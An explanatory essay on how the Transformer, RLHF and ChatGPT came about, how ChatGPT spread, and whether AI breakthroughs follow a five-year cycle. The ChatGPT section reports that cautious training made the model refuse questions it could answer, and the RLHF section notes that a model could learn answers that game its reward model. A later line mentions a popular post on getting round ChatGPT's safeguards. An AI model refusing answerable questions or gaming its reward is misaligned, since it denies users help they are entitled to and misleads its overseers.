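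In May 2017, weeks before the Transformer appeared, Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017) described its closest rival, ConvS2S, in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*. ConvS2S slides filters along a sentence much as AlexNet slid them across a picture. Like the Transformer, it processed all the words of a training sentence in parallel, added position vectors to them and used dot-product attention in every decoder layer. It produced translations about ten times faster than GNMT. But a filter covers only a few neighbouring words, so connecting distant ones takes many layers. A stack of six layers with filters five words wide covers 25 words, whereas self-attention connects any two words in one step. The Transformer therefore differed from an already published system mainly in replacing convolution with self-attention, and by mid-2017 at least two large companies were trying to replace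 recurrent networks in translation.

The earliest claimed ancestor of the Transformer is a design that Schmidhuber published in 1991. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) connects this design with self-attention. In the 1991 design, one network, whose own weights are fixed after training, keeps changing the "fast" weights of a second network as the input arrives. The fast weights form a table, which the first network updates by adding the outer product of two vectors (every number in one multiplied by every number in the other).

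The argument starts by removing softmax, so attention multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the results. In "Banks lend money", without scaling, this gives 2 × (1, 1) + 4 × (1, 0) + 6 × (2, 0) = (18, 2). Adding up the outer products of each value with its key gives a table with the rows (5, 2, 4, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and multiplying that table by the query (2, 0, 2, 0) gives the same answer. The table is the fast-weight memory, and each new word adds its outer product to it.

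The mathematics is correct, but it applies to "linear" Transformers, which replace softmax with something simpler, not to the 2017 design. A table of fixed size can hold only as many separate associations as there are numbers in a key, here four, before they interfere with each other, whereas a standard Transformer keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with the text. Vaswani and colleagues cite the LSTM, which Schmidhuber co-invented, but not the fast-weight papers. The 1991 work is better evidence that the basic idea was available early than that the 2017 team built on it.

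These precursors leave the date of the milestone open. Attention in translation dates from 2014, and a language model without recurrence from 2016. A good reason to choose 2017 is that "Attention Is All You Need" introduced a complete translation system that used only attention to connect words and beat the alternatives.

### From translation to GPT-3

Specialists noticed the paper at once. In the comments published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted it, one reviewer described a "quite strikingly different approach" that could replace recurrent networks entirely in tasks such as translation. But most people saw it as a better method for such tasks. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), a survey first posted that August, covered it in one subsection among many. By March 2019, the blog post *Transformer Networks for State of the Art Natural Language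 Processing* (2019) had called it perhaps the most groundbreaking deep learning result of 2017, and a university course had made it a homework assignment.

Two models from 2018 account for much of that change. OpenAI's GPT, released in June, used only the decoder half of the Transformer. OpenAI pretrained it to predict the next token in thousands of books, then trained it briefly on each specific task. Google's BERT, released in October, used only the encoder half. Google trained it to fill in words hidden from a large body of text, using the words on both sides of each gap. BERT set records on a range of language understanding tests. Both models got most of their ability from unlabeled text, which greatly increased the supply of training data.

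Earlier in 2018, a model called ELMo had shown that LSTMs also benefit from pretraining, so pretraining did not depend on the Transformer. The Transformer made it easier to scale up, because it could keep many chips busy at once. Devopedia's *Transformer Neural Network Architecture* dates the design's rise as an active area of research to 2019, the year of OpenAI's GPT-2. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with about 800 times as many parameters as the big translation model of 2017 and more than 10,000 times the training compute, but its design was still essentially the 2017 decoder. In 2021, Schlag and colleagues described translation, language modelling and question answering as fields that recurrent networks had previously dominated.

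The evidence for the Transformer came in stages, much of it from pretraining and scale, whereas AlexNet won people over with a single contest result. Someone who dates milestones by adoption could reasonably date the Transformer to 2018, six years after AlexNet and four before ChatGPT.

### The Transformer in 2026

Rodriguez (2026) reports in *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* that almost every leading model still contained a Transformer in July 2026. The main improvements were mostly in other areas, such as data, reinforcement learning and tool use. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish few details of their architectures, so outsiders know much more about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But there is no sign that any leading company has abandoned the Transformer. If new architectures arrived every five years, a replacement would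 have been due around 2022.

Most chatbots now use only the decoder half of the 2017 design, as GPT did. Many models now encode position by rotating the queries and keys through an angle that depends on the word's place, so that a dot product reflects the distance between two words. Rodriguez notes that leading models often use mixture-of-experts (MoE) too. Such a model replaces the fully connected network in a layer with many alternatives, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. This allows far more parameters without a matching rise in the compute per token. Shazeer had also worked on this method, which was the basis of the MoE system that the Transformer beat in 2017.

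The original design's greatest weakness is the amount of computation it needs for long texts. Translating a sentence involves a few dozen tokens, but some models now accept a million, and the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested restricting attention to nearby words, and developers now use many variations on that idea. Others have gone back to fixed-size memories. Schlag and colleagues proposed a rule for linear Transformers that looks up what the memory already holds for a key and then corrects it, instead of only adding to it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from 2025, uses a descendant of that rule in three quarters of its layers and softmax attention in the rest.

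## ChatGPT and the public release of 2022

ChatGPT was a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to hold a conversation. The company released it on a free public website on 30 November 2022, calling it a research preview and asking users to report bad answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as an "early demo" in a thread announcing the release (reprinted in Willison, 2025).

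ChatGPT was built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI already offered to software developers. OpenAI turned the model into a chatbot through post-training with RLHF, and had published a detailed test of that method in March 2022.

### How RLHF works

A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. If someone types a question about the capital of France, the model may answer it, but it may also produce more quiz questions, because web pages with one such question often have others.

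*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to treat a prompt (the text a user types) as a request. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, known as labellers, supplied the human judgements. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions on a test page, and the labellers wrote the rest.

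In the first step, labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to predict these answers token by token, as in pretraining. This step used about 13,000 prompts.

The second step produced a reward model, a separate language model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this was a quick way to collect comparisons. For each pair, training reduced the loss

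−ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *r*₁ is the score of the answer the labeller preferred and *r*₂ is the score of the other. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a labeller would prefer the first answer. If the scores are 2 and 1, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The reward model correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the labellers whose data it was trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers. Labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

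The third step was reinforcement learning, which needed no new human judgements. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tried to increase was

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln(*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*))

where *r* is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, *p* is the probability that the current model gives to that answer, *p*₀ is the probability that the model from the first step gave to it, and β sets the strength of the second term. That term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. An answer that has become twice as likely costs 0.69 × β. Without the penalty, the model could learn odd answers that get high scores from the reward model but that people would dislike.

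Training this way made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the decline by mixing in ordinary pretraining text during the third step.

RLHF itself was not new in 2022. Researchers had developed it from 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and had then used it to teach language models to summarise text. (Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came later and rely on a related kind of reinforcement learning.)

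### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Labellers then judged answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The table shows how often they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to four versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

| Rival version of GPT-3 | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
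|---|---|
| No further training | 85% |
| No further training, but with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| Further training on FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks | 78% |
| Further training on T0, another such collection | 79% |

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many.

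This measures which answers people preferred, and a model can give a preferred answer without having more knowledge. The small model had learned to do what the prompt asked, while GPT-3 often failed to. On a test of truthfulness, the small model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, but the larger InstructGPT models improved. In tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Toxic answers fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for respectful language, but tests for bias showed no significant change.

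The comparison might have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written the prompts for earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. But both groups worked for OpenAI. They had not written the prompts themselves, so they sometimes had to guess what a customer wanted.

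### How little was new in ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same three steps as InstructGPT but somewhat different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted to dialogue. The trainers also chatted with the model and ranked alternative replies. The launch post compares the two models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if the visit had happened and described how excited Columbus was, while ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506.

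In the post, OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave false answers that sounded plausible, and that slightly rewording a question could turn a refusal into a correct answer. It explained that the reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. The model was also wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers.

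ChatGPT's developers did not regard it as a leap. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said standard tests showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and the models just before it. Jan Leike, who led the team working on making AI do what users want, said customers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. Liam Fedus said the team had not wanted to oversell it as a big advance, although the conversational data had helped a great deal. GPT-4, which would score better on log-perplexity, was already in development, according to a history of the launch on TechYes (2024).

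Schulman was comparing ChatGPT with its immediate predecessors, not with the GPT-3 of 2020. Developers had seen the progress since 2020 in stages, but most of the public saw it all at once.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were "not particularly innovative". Popular Science reported that he also said Google, Meta and half a dozen start-ups had very similar models. LeCun worked for a competitor, but Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, found that AI researchers generally agreed with his basic point, and OpenAI's staff said much the same about their model.

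### Was usability the advance?

Leike replied that the model was no more capable than its predecessors but was closer to what people wanted, because it talked in dialogue, was easy to access, and tried to be helpful. He called that "amazing progress". Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, compared the launch to that of Netscape Navigator. Web browsers had existed since 1990, but most people discovered the internet only after Netscape appeared in 1994. The comparison also supports LeCun, since Netscape did not invent the browser.

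The InstructGPT experiment supports Leike's claim that usability can improve a great deal while the underlying model stays the same. But the public did not notice that improvement, which came months before ChatGPT. At about the same time as the chatbot, OpenAI also released text-davinci-003, another model in the GPT-3.5 series. VentureBeat reported that it also used RLHF, but it was a tool for developers and never became widely known. ChatGPT's popularity therefore probably owed more to its conversational format, free access and simple web page than to RLHF alone. Nobody has tested these factors separately, and Leike admitted that OpenAI did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

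OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to be so popular either. Forbes, quoted by Willison, reported that the company had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. It returned to the chatbot in November, after those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had drawn wide attention. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody there had thought the chatbot was really useful. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. One million people signed up in the first five days.

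The five-year spacing depends partly on ChatGPT's launch date, which resulted from a late decision that OpenAI could easily have made differently. The model behind ChatGPT was nearly a year old at launch.

### The other chatbots of 2022

Several large companies had chatbots or similar systems, and some had released them before ChatGPT.

| System | Company | Public release | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
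| Tay | Microsoft | 2016 | Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day after users provoked racist posts |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | August 2022 | It stayed online but attracted little interest |
| LaMDA | Google | August 2022, in a limited version | Google had still not released it fully in January 2023 |
| Galactica | Meta | November 2022 | Meta withdrew it after three days |

LeCun said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". According to Tiku's Washington Post article *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), it would change the subject if a user asked about religion, whereas ChatGPT would write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because BlenderBot also made racist comments. The New York Times (2023) reported that it told users Donald Trump was still president and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,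 was "creepy". BlenderBot was more restricted than ChatGPT and less reliable.

Two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work. It wrote a research paper on the history of bears in space when a user asked for one. ChatGPT invented things too, so false answers alone do not explain the different outcomes. Galactica's errors were probably less forgivable because a tool for writing scientific papers has to be right. OpenAI had also presented ChatGPT as an experiment and published a list of its faults. One Google employee told Tiku that people saw OpenAI as newer and as having "fewer sins to pay for" than the big companies.

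OpenAI also had a record of what people asked its models, which companies that kept their models private lacked. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told Tiku that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that the company had gained from two years of public feedback. InstructGPT offers some evidence for this. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while question answering and classification, which are common in academic collections, made up only about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues thought this was one reason labellers preferred InstructGPT to the versions trained on FLAN and T0.

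Google was the company best placed to release something similar. For years, employees had sent memos proposing chat functions for its search engine. But a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google could be liable if the answer was harmful. Some staff also blamed fear of bad publicity. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had dismissed as co-leader of its AI ethics team, thought the company lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

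### Counting the users

The widely repeated figure of 100 million ChatGPT users by January 2023 was an outside estimate. Hu (2023) explained for Reuters, in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, that the bank UBS based it on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. Similarweb estimated an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double December's level. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users at the end of December, according to the technology policy institute ITIF (2023).

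UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and called this the fastest growth of any consumer internet application in 20 years. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram two and a half years. The comparison is rough because the TikTok and Instagram figures came from a different firm, and estimates of website visitors can count one person twice. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gave UBS's figure as 123 million. Still, errors of that size are too small to explain the gap between two months and nine.

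OpenAI later published weekly figures, which IT之家 collected. The table shows some of them.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | more than 900 million |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

ChatGPT's weekly users reached 100 million ten months after its monthly users did, by UBS's estimate. Many early visitors may have tried the chatbot only once or twice. Growth in absolute terms was fastest between December 2024 and October 2025, when ChatGPT gained 500 million weekly users. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. Early users were disproportionately male, but the gender gap narrowed sharply, and adoption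 grew faster in lower-income countries.

Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported that by December 2026 more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, counting both individuals and business accounts. That is about one in twelve weekly users. OpenAI's totals are not always comparable. The billion active users it announced in 2026 included people who used its programming tool, Codex, according to CTV News. The company had reportedly expected to reach that number earlier in the year, but its rivals had grown stronger.

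### What the release changed

ChatGPT changed the plans of investors and rival companies within weeks. In January 2023 Microsoft, which had already backed OpenAI, announced another investment of several billion dollars, which press reports put at $10 billion. Microsoft also began to build the technology into its Office software and the Bing search engine, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). By February 2026 OpenAI was raising $110 billion from investors including Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia, according to ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*. Later models and their revenue also helped to attract that money, so the 2022 launch does not account for all of it.

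Language researchers felt the change too. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes Christopher Potts of Stanford saying that something very significant had happened to the field, "and also to people". Iz Beltagy, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, recalled that problems many colleagues were working on disappeared in a day. Another researcher, R. Thomas McCoy, said that whole types of research stopped being interesting or practical for academics. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Schulman's view that the abilities had barely changed, unless many specialists had not realised how good the existing models were. If so, part of the release's effect was that it showed the field what those models could do, much as the 2012 contest did for computer vision.

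Google managers declared a "code red" over AI products and proposed a faster route through the company's risk reviews, according to a New York Times report that Tiku cites. Google's parent company, Alphabet, later merged its research groups Google Brain and DeepMind and turned towards applied work. Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* presents the merger as a response to ChatGPT. Both Google and Meta already had large language models, so the launch mainly affected how quickly they turned research into products and how much risk they accepted.

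Meta employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI releases, and the company later put much of its effort into matching OpenAI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that LeCun was leaving after 12 years to start a company. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, saw his departure as a sign of how far Meta had moved from seeking the next new idea to copying ChatGPT.

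## The view that a breakthrough comes about every five years

People who see a five-year cycle in the three milestones expect a fourth around the end of 2027. The most careful argument for such a cycle comes from a researcher who did not count ChatGPT.

### Wentworth's extrapolation

John Wentworth studies AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, and posts a yearly update on his plans on the forum LessWrong. A reader commenting on "The Plan – 2022 Update" asked whether human-level AI was really still 9 to 14 years away. Wentworth replied that it was probably one more shift on the scale of the Transformer away. The models of 2020 to 2022 were far better than those from before the Transformer, and he expected another improvement of that size to bring at least human-level ability, perhaps a few years after the shift. His forecast therefore depended on when the next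 shift would come.

In 2014 or 2015 he told a professor that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) looked like every earlier wave of enthusiasm for AI. People would make grand claims, the methods would prove unreliable, and a winter would follow before a new approach took over. Each wave lasted 10 to 15 years. He thought this was basically correct until the Transformer appeared while enthusiasm was still high. That shift took only about five years, and by late 2022 another five had passed. "Naively extrapolating", as he put it, the next shift was due, but it had not come.

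Wentworth said the next shift was already slightly late, and that he would lean towards expecting a much longer wait if it didn't come within another year or two. He put the chance of human-level AI within about five years at 20–30%. He also had doubts about the five-year cycle, because the Transformer had arrived unusually quickly and was only one data point, and he expected the next shift to be harder to find.

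Wentworth published his comment shortly after ChatGPT launched. LessWrong (2022) dates the post he commented under to 20:43 UTC on 1 December 2022, the day after the launch. By 2 December the forum had several posts about the chatbot, and one on getting round its safeguards became one of the most popular of the week. Wentworth mentioned that he had drafted the passage for the post and then cut it, so he may have written it before the launch. But he published it afterwards, and the published version still said that no shift had come.

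A defender of the five-year view could answer that ChatGPT was the missing shift. The Transformer was published in June 2017, 4.7 years after AlexNet, and another 4.7 years leads to February 2022. OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022 and published its RLHF method that March. This match to within weeks is the strongest point in favour of the view.

Wentworth, however, was looking for a new method that opened up whole new classes of applications. He had rejected diffusion models, the technique behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, because he thought they did not do this. ChatGPT may have opened up such applications, but it used a five-year-old architecture and, according to its developers, had no substantial gain in raw ability. Counting it as the third shift therefore changes the definition partway through the series.

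The two years ended in December 2024. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model that September, more than seven years after the Transformer. But Wentworth guessed, without much confidence, that the excitement about such models was very overblown. If so, he thought, one more Transformer-sized shift was still missing, ten years was a reasonable estimate for AI that could improve itself, and another AI winter was likely within a year or so. If he was wrong about reasoning models, he expected self-improving AI in two or three years. No winter came, and investment kept growing.

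By his count, the record contains one complete gap between breakthroughs, from 2012 to 2017. The next gap lasted more than seven years if reasoning models ended it, and otherwise was still open after more than nine. One complete gap is not enough to establish a regular cycle, and the second gap is longer than the first in either case.

### A different technique every decade

Other observers have seen slower rhythms. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked the words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of a large public archive from 1993 to November 2018, and found three changes. By the early 2000s, researchers had moved from hand-written rules to machine learning, in which a program extracts the rules from data. Of the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those that declined most, while "data", "network"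 and "performance" grew. Neural networks took over from the early 2010s, after AlexNet. Interest in reinforcement learning then rose quickly, which Hao traced to an October 2015 victory by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go.

Hao set these changes in a longer sequence, with one leading technique per decade:

- late 1950s and 1960s: neural networks
- 1970s: symbolic approaches, which reason with logical rules
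- 1980s: knowledge-based systems, the family that includes expert systems
- 1990s: Bayesian networks, which calculate with the probabilities of linked events
- 2000s: support vector machines, which sort examples by finding the widest gap between two categories
- 2010s: neural networks again

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her the 2020s should be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end. He did not know what would replace it.

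The forecast has failed so far, because the large language models that took over AI research in the 2020s are deep neural networks. Hao and Domingos expected deep learning itself to lose its dominance. The pattern could still hold if it counts smaller changes within deep learning, such as Transformers replacing the convolutional and recurrent networks of the 2010s.

The evidence for the decade pattern was also thinner than the headline number suggests. Hao's papers begin in 1993, as she acknowledged, so the earlier decades in her sequence come from the general history of the field, not from her count. Even within the count, the 1990s and 2000s don't fit the pattern well. She described steady competition in those years between neural networks, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other methods, which makes it hard to argue that any of them dominated for a decade.

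Skycak suggests a still longer cycle in *The Cycle of AI*. Every couple of decades, he writes, people get excited about some advance, expect human-level AI soon, and later decide that the advance was never really AI. His examples are search programs around 1960, expert systems around 1980, statistical learning around 2000, neural networks around 2010 and Transformers around 2020. The gaps between these dates shrink from 20 years to 10 after 2000. He also describes a cycle of public enthusiasm, and does not claim that the advances themselves arrive at regular intervals.

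The same history has therefore yielded rhythms of five, ten and twenty years. Observers get different periods because they count different things.

### How surprising are the even gaps?

The three milestones have fairly definite dates. The 2012 contest results came out on 30 September, and KDnuggets' *Ten Years of AI in Review* (2023) also places AlexNet's win in that month. The Transformer paper appeared online on 12 June 2017, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first gap is 1,716 days, or 4.70 years, and the second is 1,997 days, or 5.47 years. Repeating the average gap of 5.08 years would put the next milestone at the end of December 2027. The shorter gap would give August 2027, and the longer one May 2028. As of December 2026, none of these dates has arrived.

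To judge whether these gaps are unusually even, one needs to know what chance would produce. The standard model is a Poisson process, in which events occur at random with a constant average rate. If the rate is λ events a year, the chance of waiting more than *t* years for the next event is

e^(−λ*t*)

This chance does not depend on how long one has waited already. A Poisson process has no memory, and no event is ever overdue.

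The probability density for a first gap of *x* years followed by a second gap of *y* years is

λe^(−λ*x*) × λe^(−λ*y*) = λ²e^(−λ(*x* + *y*))

The result depends only on the total, *x* + *y*, so for a given total, the middle event is equally likely to fall at any point between the outer two. The first gap's share of the total is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the rate.

For the three milestones, that share is 1,716 / 3,713, or 0.462. Gaps at least this even require a share between 0.462 and 0.538, which covers 7.6% of the possibilities, so random events would produce them about one time in 13. That is mildly surprising, but it does not meet even the 5% threshold that many scientists use for a single test planned in advance. The result would be 13 times as likely under a theory that guaranteed gaps this even as under chance, which is not enough to make an initially doubtful theory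 probable.

The forecast for the next breakthrough depends heavily on the choice of model. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses Lindy's Law instead of a regular rhythm or a Poisson process. This rule of thumb says that a wait that has lasted *T* years will probably last about as long again. The chance that it ends within the next *t* years is *t* / (*t* + *T*). Nine years after the Transformer, Alexander expected an equally revolutionary method in about another nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. The table applies all three models to the four years since ChatGPT, as of early December 2026.

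| Model | Effect of having waited four years | Chance of a new milestone by the end of 2027 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular cycle of 5.08 years | The wait is nearly over | About 50% | End of 2027 |
| Poisson process with the same average | None | 19% | Mid-2030 |
| Lindy's Law | The remaining wait is probably longer | 21% | End of 2030 |

Wentworth promised to expect a longer wait if the shift did not come, which is closer to Lindy's Law than to a cycle. Someone who was sure of the cycle would have taken each year without the shift as a sign that it was near.

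### Choosing the milestones and the dates

The 7.6% figure is valid only if somebody chose the three milestones before looking at the dates. People chose them afterwards from a much longer list of candidates, and some sets of three were bound to look evenly spaced.

Writers make very different lists of breakthroughs. The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* (2024) leaves out the Transformer and goes from AlexNet to GPT-2 in 2019, a gap of seven years. Alexander's list of the main discoveries behind today's language models has modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. Those gaps of seven, five and two years would suggest acceleration. Turner's *10 AI milestones of the last 10 years* has ten entries for a single decade.

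There are 120 ways to choose three breakthroughs from ten candidates. If the dates were random, each set of three would have a 7.6% chance of being as evenly spaced as AlexNet, the Transformer and ChatGPT, so about nine of the 120 would be.

The calculation can also be done with real dates. One reasonable list of ten breakthroughs is AlexNet, attention in translation (September 2014), ResNet (December 2015), AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol (March 2016), the Transformer, BERT (October 2018), GPT-2 (February 2019), GPT-3 (May 2020), ChatGPT and the first reasoning model (September 2024). Of the 120 possible sets of three, twelve are spaced at least as evenly as AlexNet, the Transformer and ChatGPT. Some are spaced much more evenly. AlexNet, ResNet and GPT-2 came 3.2 years apart, and the two gaps differ by only four days. Someone who extended that series in 2019 would have forecast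 another breakthrough for April 2022. Attention, BERT and ChatGPT came 4.1 years apart, with gaps that differ by ten days, and the next date in that series is January 2027.

A different list of ten would give a different count. But three evenly spaced breakthroughs are clearly easy to find, and people remember the ones that are a round number of years apart.

The result also depends on which date stands for each milestone.

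| Dates used | First gap (years) | Second gap (years) | First gap's share | Chance of gaps at least this even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's win, Transformer paper online, ChatGPT launch | 4.70 | 5.47 | 0.46 | 7.6% |
| AlexNet and the Transformer at their conferences, ChatGPT launch | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.50 | Under 1% |
| AlexNet's win, Transformer paper online, OpenAI's RLHF paper (March 2022) | 4.70 | 4.73 | 0.50 | 0.3% |
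| AlexNet's win, BERT, ChatGPT launch | 6.03 | 4.14 | 0.59 | 19% |

The five-year gaps in the second row look almost exact because all three events coincided with the same annual conference. Krizhevsky and colleagues presented their paper at NIPS in early December 2012, Vaswani and colleagues presented theirs there in early December 2017, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT during the 2022 conference. Dates taken from an annual conference are always a whole number of years apart. If the first and last events are ten years apart and the middle one is equally likely to fall in any of the nine years between, it has a one in nine chance (11%) of falling exactly halfway.

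The third row is the best version for the rhythm view because it uses the date of a method rather than a product. It would have put the next breakthrough in November 2026, more than a year before the forecast based on the ChatGPT launch. The last row replaces the Transformer with BERT, on the ground that the architecture's wider influence dates from 2018, and the intervals become much less even.

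Adding a milestone disrupts the five-year pattern more than moving one does. AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the first reasoning model could each reasonably be added.

| Milestone added to the original three | Gaps in years |
|---|---|
| None | 4.70, 5.47 |
| AlphaGo (March 2016) | 3.46, 1.24, 5.47 |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 4.70, 2.96, 2.51 |
| First reasoning model (September 2024) | 4.70, 5.47, 1.79 |
| All three | 3.46, 1.24, 2.96, 2.51, 1.79 |

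A defender of the five-year view can exclude AlphaGo because it played a single game, GPT-3 because it was a larger GPT-2, and reasoning models because they are a form of post-training. But similar reasoning would exclude ChatGPT, which was a further-trained version of an existing model. Counting only changes in public use would keep ChatGPT but exclude AlexNet and the Transformer.

A forecast could still support the rhythm view if it specified in advance what kind of event counts and when one should occur, such as between August 2027 and May 2028.

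### The long dispute over waves of innovation

Economists have argued about a similar question with far more data. In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev described waves of roughly half a century in prices and output. Joseph Schumpeter later attributed such waves to innovation, and in 1975 Gerhard Mensch argued that basic innovations, those that create new industries, come in clusters. He reasoned that companies neglect radical ideas in good times, when they can profit from the technology they already have, and try something new when a depression cuts their profits and leaves them little choice.

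Mensch distinguished an invention, the first working version of an idea, from an innovation, its first commercial use, and found that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations. In his terms, the Transformer was an invention and ChatGPT an innovation.

The critics' first complaint also applies to the AI lists. Mensch took many of his dates from a 1958 book on invention whose compilers never intended a representative sample. There is no objective way to decide which innovations are basic, and their dates are often disputable. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, reviewed the later work and found deeper statistical problems. Few of the researchers had realised that they should compare claimed clusters with a Poisson process. Two of them, Alfred Kleinknecht and Solomos Solomou, divided the years into periods, usually using the dates of the long waves themselves, and compared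 the number of innovations in each. This risks picking out stretches that happened to be busy or quiet, much as choosing milestones afterwards does.

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) merged two earlier lists of basic innovations, counting each innovation once and using its earliest listed date. They fitted a Poisson regression, which treats the number of innovations each year as random but lets the average rate change over time. The rate rose over the period, so the model had to include a trend.

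If innovations arrived at random at a steady rate (a Poisson process), the variance of the yearly counts would equal their mean. Silverberg and Verspagen found a higher variance even after allowing for the trend, which means that innovations clustered more than such a process would produce. But they found no evidence that the clusters came at regular intervals or that one busy spell made another more likely. An earlier version, *Breaking the waves* (2000), concluded that economists who explained long waves by clusters of innovation had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

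De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached the opposite result from the same list, which covers 1764 to 1976. They added a repeating wave to the Poisson regression and tried every length from 1 to 66 years. The fit was best at about 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years, so they put all five waves into one model and concluded that innovations follow all of them.

One of the five is a five-year cycle, and its p-value, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance, was 0.008. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the search covered 66 lengths. Testing that many at the 5% level would produce about three false cycles on average, and three of the five waves passed that level. The 13-year and 34-year waves did not. The 61-year wave had a p-value of 0.0001, too small for the search alone to explain, but the data cover only three and a half such waves. The model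 also assumes that the variance equals the mean, although Silverberg and Verspagen had found extra bunching in the same data, and random bunches can look like waves in such a model. De Groot and Franses noted that the lengths were remarkably close to the Fibonacci numbers (5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55), but said they would need more evidence before drawing any conclusion from this.

Silverberg compares the search for such cycles to gamblers reading patterns into a roulette wheel, though he adds that even a roulette wheel may have subtle regularities. He advises that the data cover at least one complete cycle and preferably several, so a claim about 50-year waves needs 100 to 200 years of records. Economists still disagree about such cycles after studying two centuries of innovations, and the AI sequence has only two gaps between breakthroughs.

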